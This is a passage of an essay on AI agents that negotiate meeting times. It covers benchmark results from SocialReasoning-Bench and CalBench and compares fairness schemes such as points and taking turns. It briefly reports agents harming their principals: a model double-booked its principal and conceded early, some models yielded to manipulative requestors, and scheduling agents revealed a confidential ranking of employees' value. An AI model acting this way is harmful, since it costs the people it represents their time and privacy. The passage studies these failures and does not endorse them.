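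Language models remove some of these obstacles. An agent can write to anyone with an email address and estimate its principal's preferences instead of asking for numbers. But when it writes to strangers, nobody hands out points, checks calendars or makes anyone attend, and the 1994 design relied on all of these.

### Tests of language models as schedulers

In the calendar part of SocialReasoning-Bench, Microsoft tested whether a model protects its principal's time. The model manages one person's calendar for a day and has a score for how much that person likes each slot. Another agent, always Gemini 3 Flash, requests a meeting and has exactly opposite preferences. The requesting agent's opening proposal always conflicts with something in the calendar, but at least three slots are free for both sides. The two agents have up to ten rounds to negotiate. The result is 1 if the meeting lands in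 the principal's favorite common slot and 0 if it lands in the requestor's favorite.

GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged below the midpoint of 0.5. In one case, GPT-4.1 proposed its principal's favorite slot and then gave in early. In another, it accepted the first proposal without checking and double-booked its principal.

How often the agents accepted a poor slot is less clear. Microsoft also counted the tasks in which an agent both scored at least 0.5 and negotiated carefully. GPT-4.1 did both in 63% of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 90%, so they accepted a slot below the midpoint in at most 37% and 10% of tasks, respectively. With so few poor slots, Gemini's average could be below 0.5 only if nearly all of its good results were barely above 0.5, so the averages and the counts may come from different sets of runs.

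Instructions to check every source and press for the best possible time raised GPT-5.4's result by 0.21. They made almost no difference to GPT-4.1, and their effect on the other two models was in between. Some requestors also tried to manipulate the agent. The three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with these requestors, and those models' results dropped substantially.

Newer models do not consistently do better. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version of the calendar task in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. GPT-4.1 scored 0.67, GPT-5.1 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.70. Training may matter more. A small open model's score rose from 0.30 to 0.54 after it practiced the task with its principal's result as the only reward.

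These scores measure how well an agent gets its way, not how fairly it schedules. The two principals want opposite things, so the 0.21 that GPT-5.4 gained came from the other principal. If both sides gave their agents the same instructions, the gains would probably cancel out. An average of 0.5 might be the fairest result in this test, since an agent that always scored 1 would always get its way at the other side's expense.

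*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring fairness. Five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, have to schedule five meetings one after another. Three of the five principals attend each meeting. Most slots already hold errands, and in the harder half of the 90 tasks, moving an errand carries a penalty of 1, 2 or 3 points for its owner. The agents can message each other before each one commits to a time.

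The table shows some results from the harder half. "Extra cost" is how much more disruption a principal suffered than under the best possible schedule, for the meetings that took place. "Uneven burden" is how far a principal's share of the extra cost was from the group average, so lower is fairer.

| Agent | Meetings scheduled | Extra cost | Uneven burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 |
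| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| Fixed program | 100% | 0.32 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.4 Mini shared its principal's free times as often as other models did, but it mentioned how inconvenient a time would be for its principal in only 6% of the messages that Zou and colleagues checked, compared with 29% for the other models. Withholding this information protected the principal's privacy but wasted their time, because the agent's teammates had little reason to avoid inconvenient times. The principal seems to have borne much of the extra inconvenience.

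The fixed program uses no language model. Every agent tells the organizer how much of a burden each slot would be, and the organizer picks the least burdensome. The program scheduled every meeting and shared the burden more evenly than five of the seven models. Part of its advantage is that all five agents followed the same procedure, while the language models worked in mixed teams. It also reveals each agent's burden for every slot, and programs that revealed much less scheduled only about half to two-thirds of the meetings. CalBench assumes that all agents tell the truth. If the agents represented real people, the fixed program would encourage the exaggeration that pivot payments are meant to prevent.

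### Whose time gives way

In these tests, the person with the less insistent agent gives way. Each concession is small, perhaps a call at 5 instead of 2, but a person whose agent always concedes loses many late afternoons in a year. Making an agent more insistent also seems easy, since a paragraph of instructions or some training on a small model was enough.

Seniority complicates this. Microsoft notes that pushing too hard on a senior executive may damage a valuable relationship, but leaves the matter to future work. A point system can give a manager extra weight and still reward honesty. If Ana's reports count double, A beats B by 20 to 13, and she gives up 6.5 points, half of the 13 that Ben and Cem lose. She gets her way more often and for fewer points, but still gains nothing by lying in her report for that meeting.

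Somebody has to write the weights down, which is a problem because most employers know whose time counts for more but would rather not publish the figures. The Electric Elves used a ranking of employees' value to settle clashes between meetings, and the agents revealed it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 44*. A company that wants weights should probably attach them to roles or kinds of meeting, such as meetings about a client deadline, rather than to individuals.

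Taking turns is much simpler. The person whose turn it is chooses the time, so they have no reason to lie. If Ana, Ben and Cem keep the preferences from the first example and each chooses once, Ana gets 10 points of value over the three meetings, Ben 14 and Cem 12. Always picking the slot with the highest total would give them 0, 21 and 18. Taking turns lowers the group's total from 39 points to 36, but it keeps Ana from losing every time.

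Whether that is worth it depends on what fairness means. Ephrati and colleagues maximize the total gain, and say they prefer gains of 0 and 11 for two people to 5 each. Grubshtein and Meisels, in *Cost of cooperation for scheduling meetings*, consider an egalitarian rule that maximizes the smallest gain, which would choose 5 each. Maximizing the total seems reasonable for a single meeting, but few people would accept a weekly arrangement in which the same person always loses.

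Taking turns doesn't account for how much each person cares. Ana might insist on A in her week even if she barely prefers it and Ben would miss his daughter's recital. Their agents could fix this by trading turns, with Ben taking Ana's week and giving up two of his own later. They would be haggling again, but with a clear fallback and a record of who owes whom. Taking turns also requires a series of meetings among the same people, so it doesn't help with a single call to a client.

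Letting people decide makes most sense when a mistake would cause serious problems or the reason for a preference is private. Ben may not want his agent to tell anyone about a medical appointment, but he can decide for himself whether to move it. But people have limited attention, and the person who answers first, or whose boss is waiting, may still give way.

For a regular meeting of a few colleagues, taking turns, with the option to trade them, is probably best. Points might be worth the effort in a large company that schedules hundreds of meetings a week, if agents assign them. In either case, the agent should ask before it moves an existing commitment, and it needs a safe default if it gets no answer. Keeping the current time is usually safer than canceling, as the Elves' principals learned.
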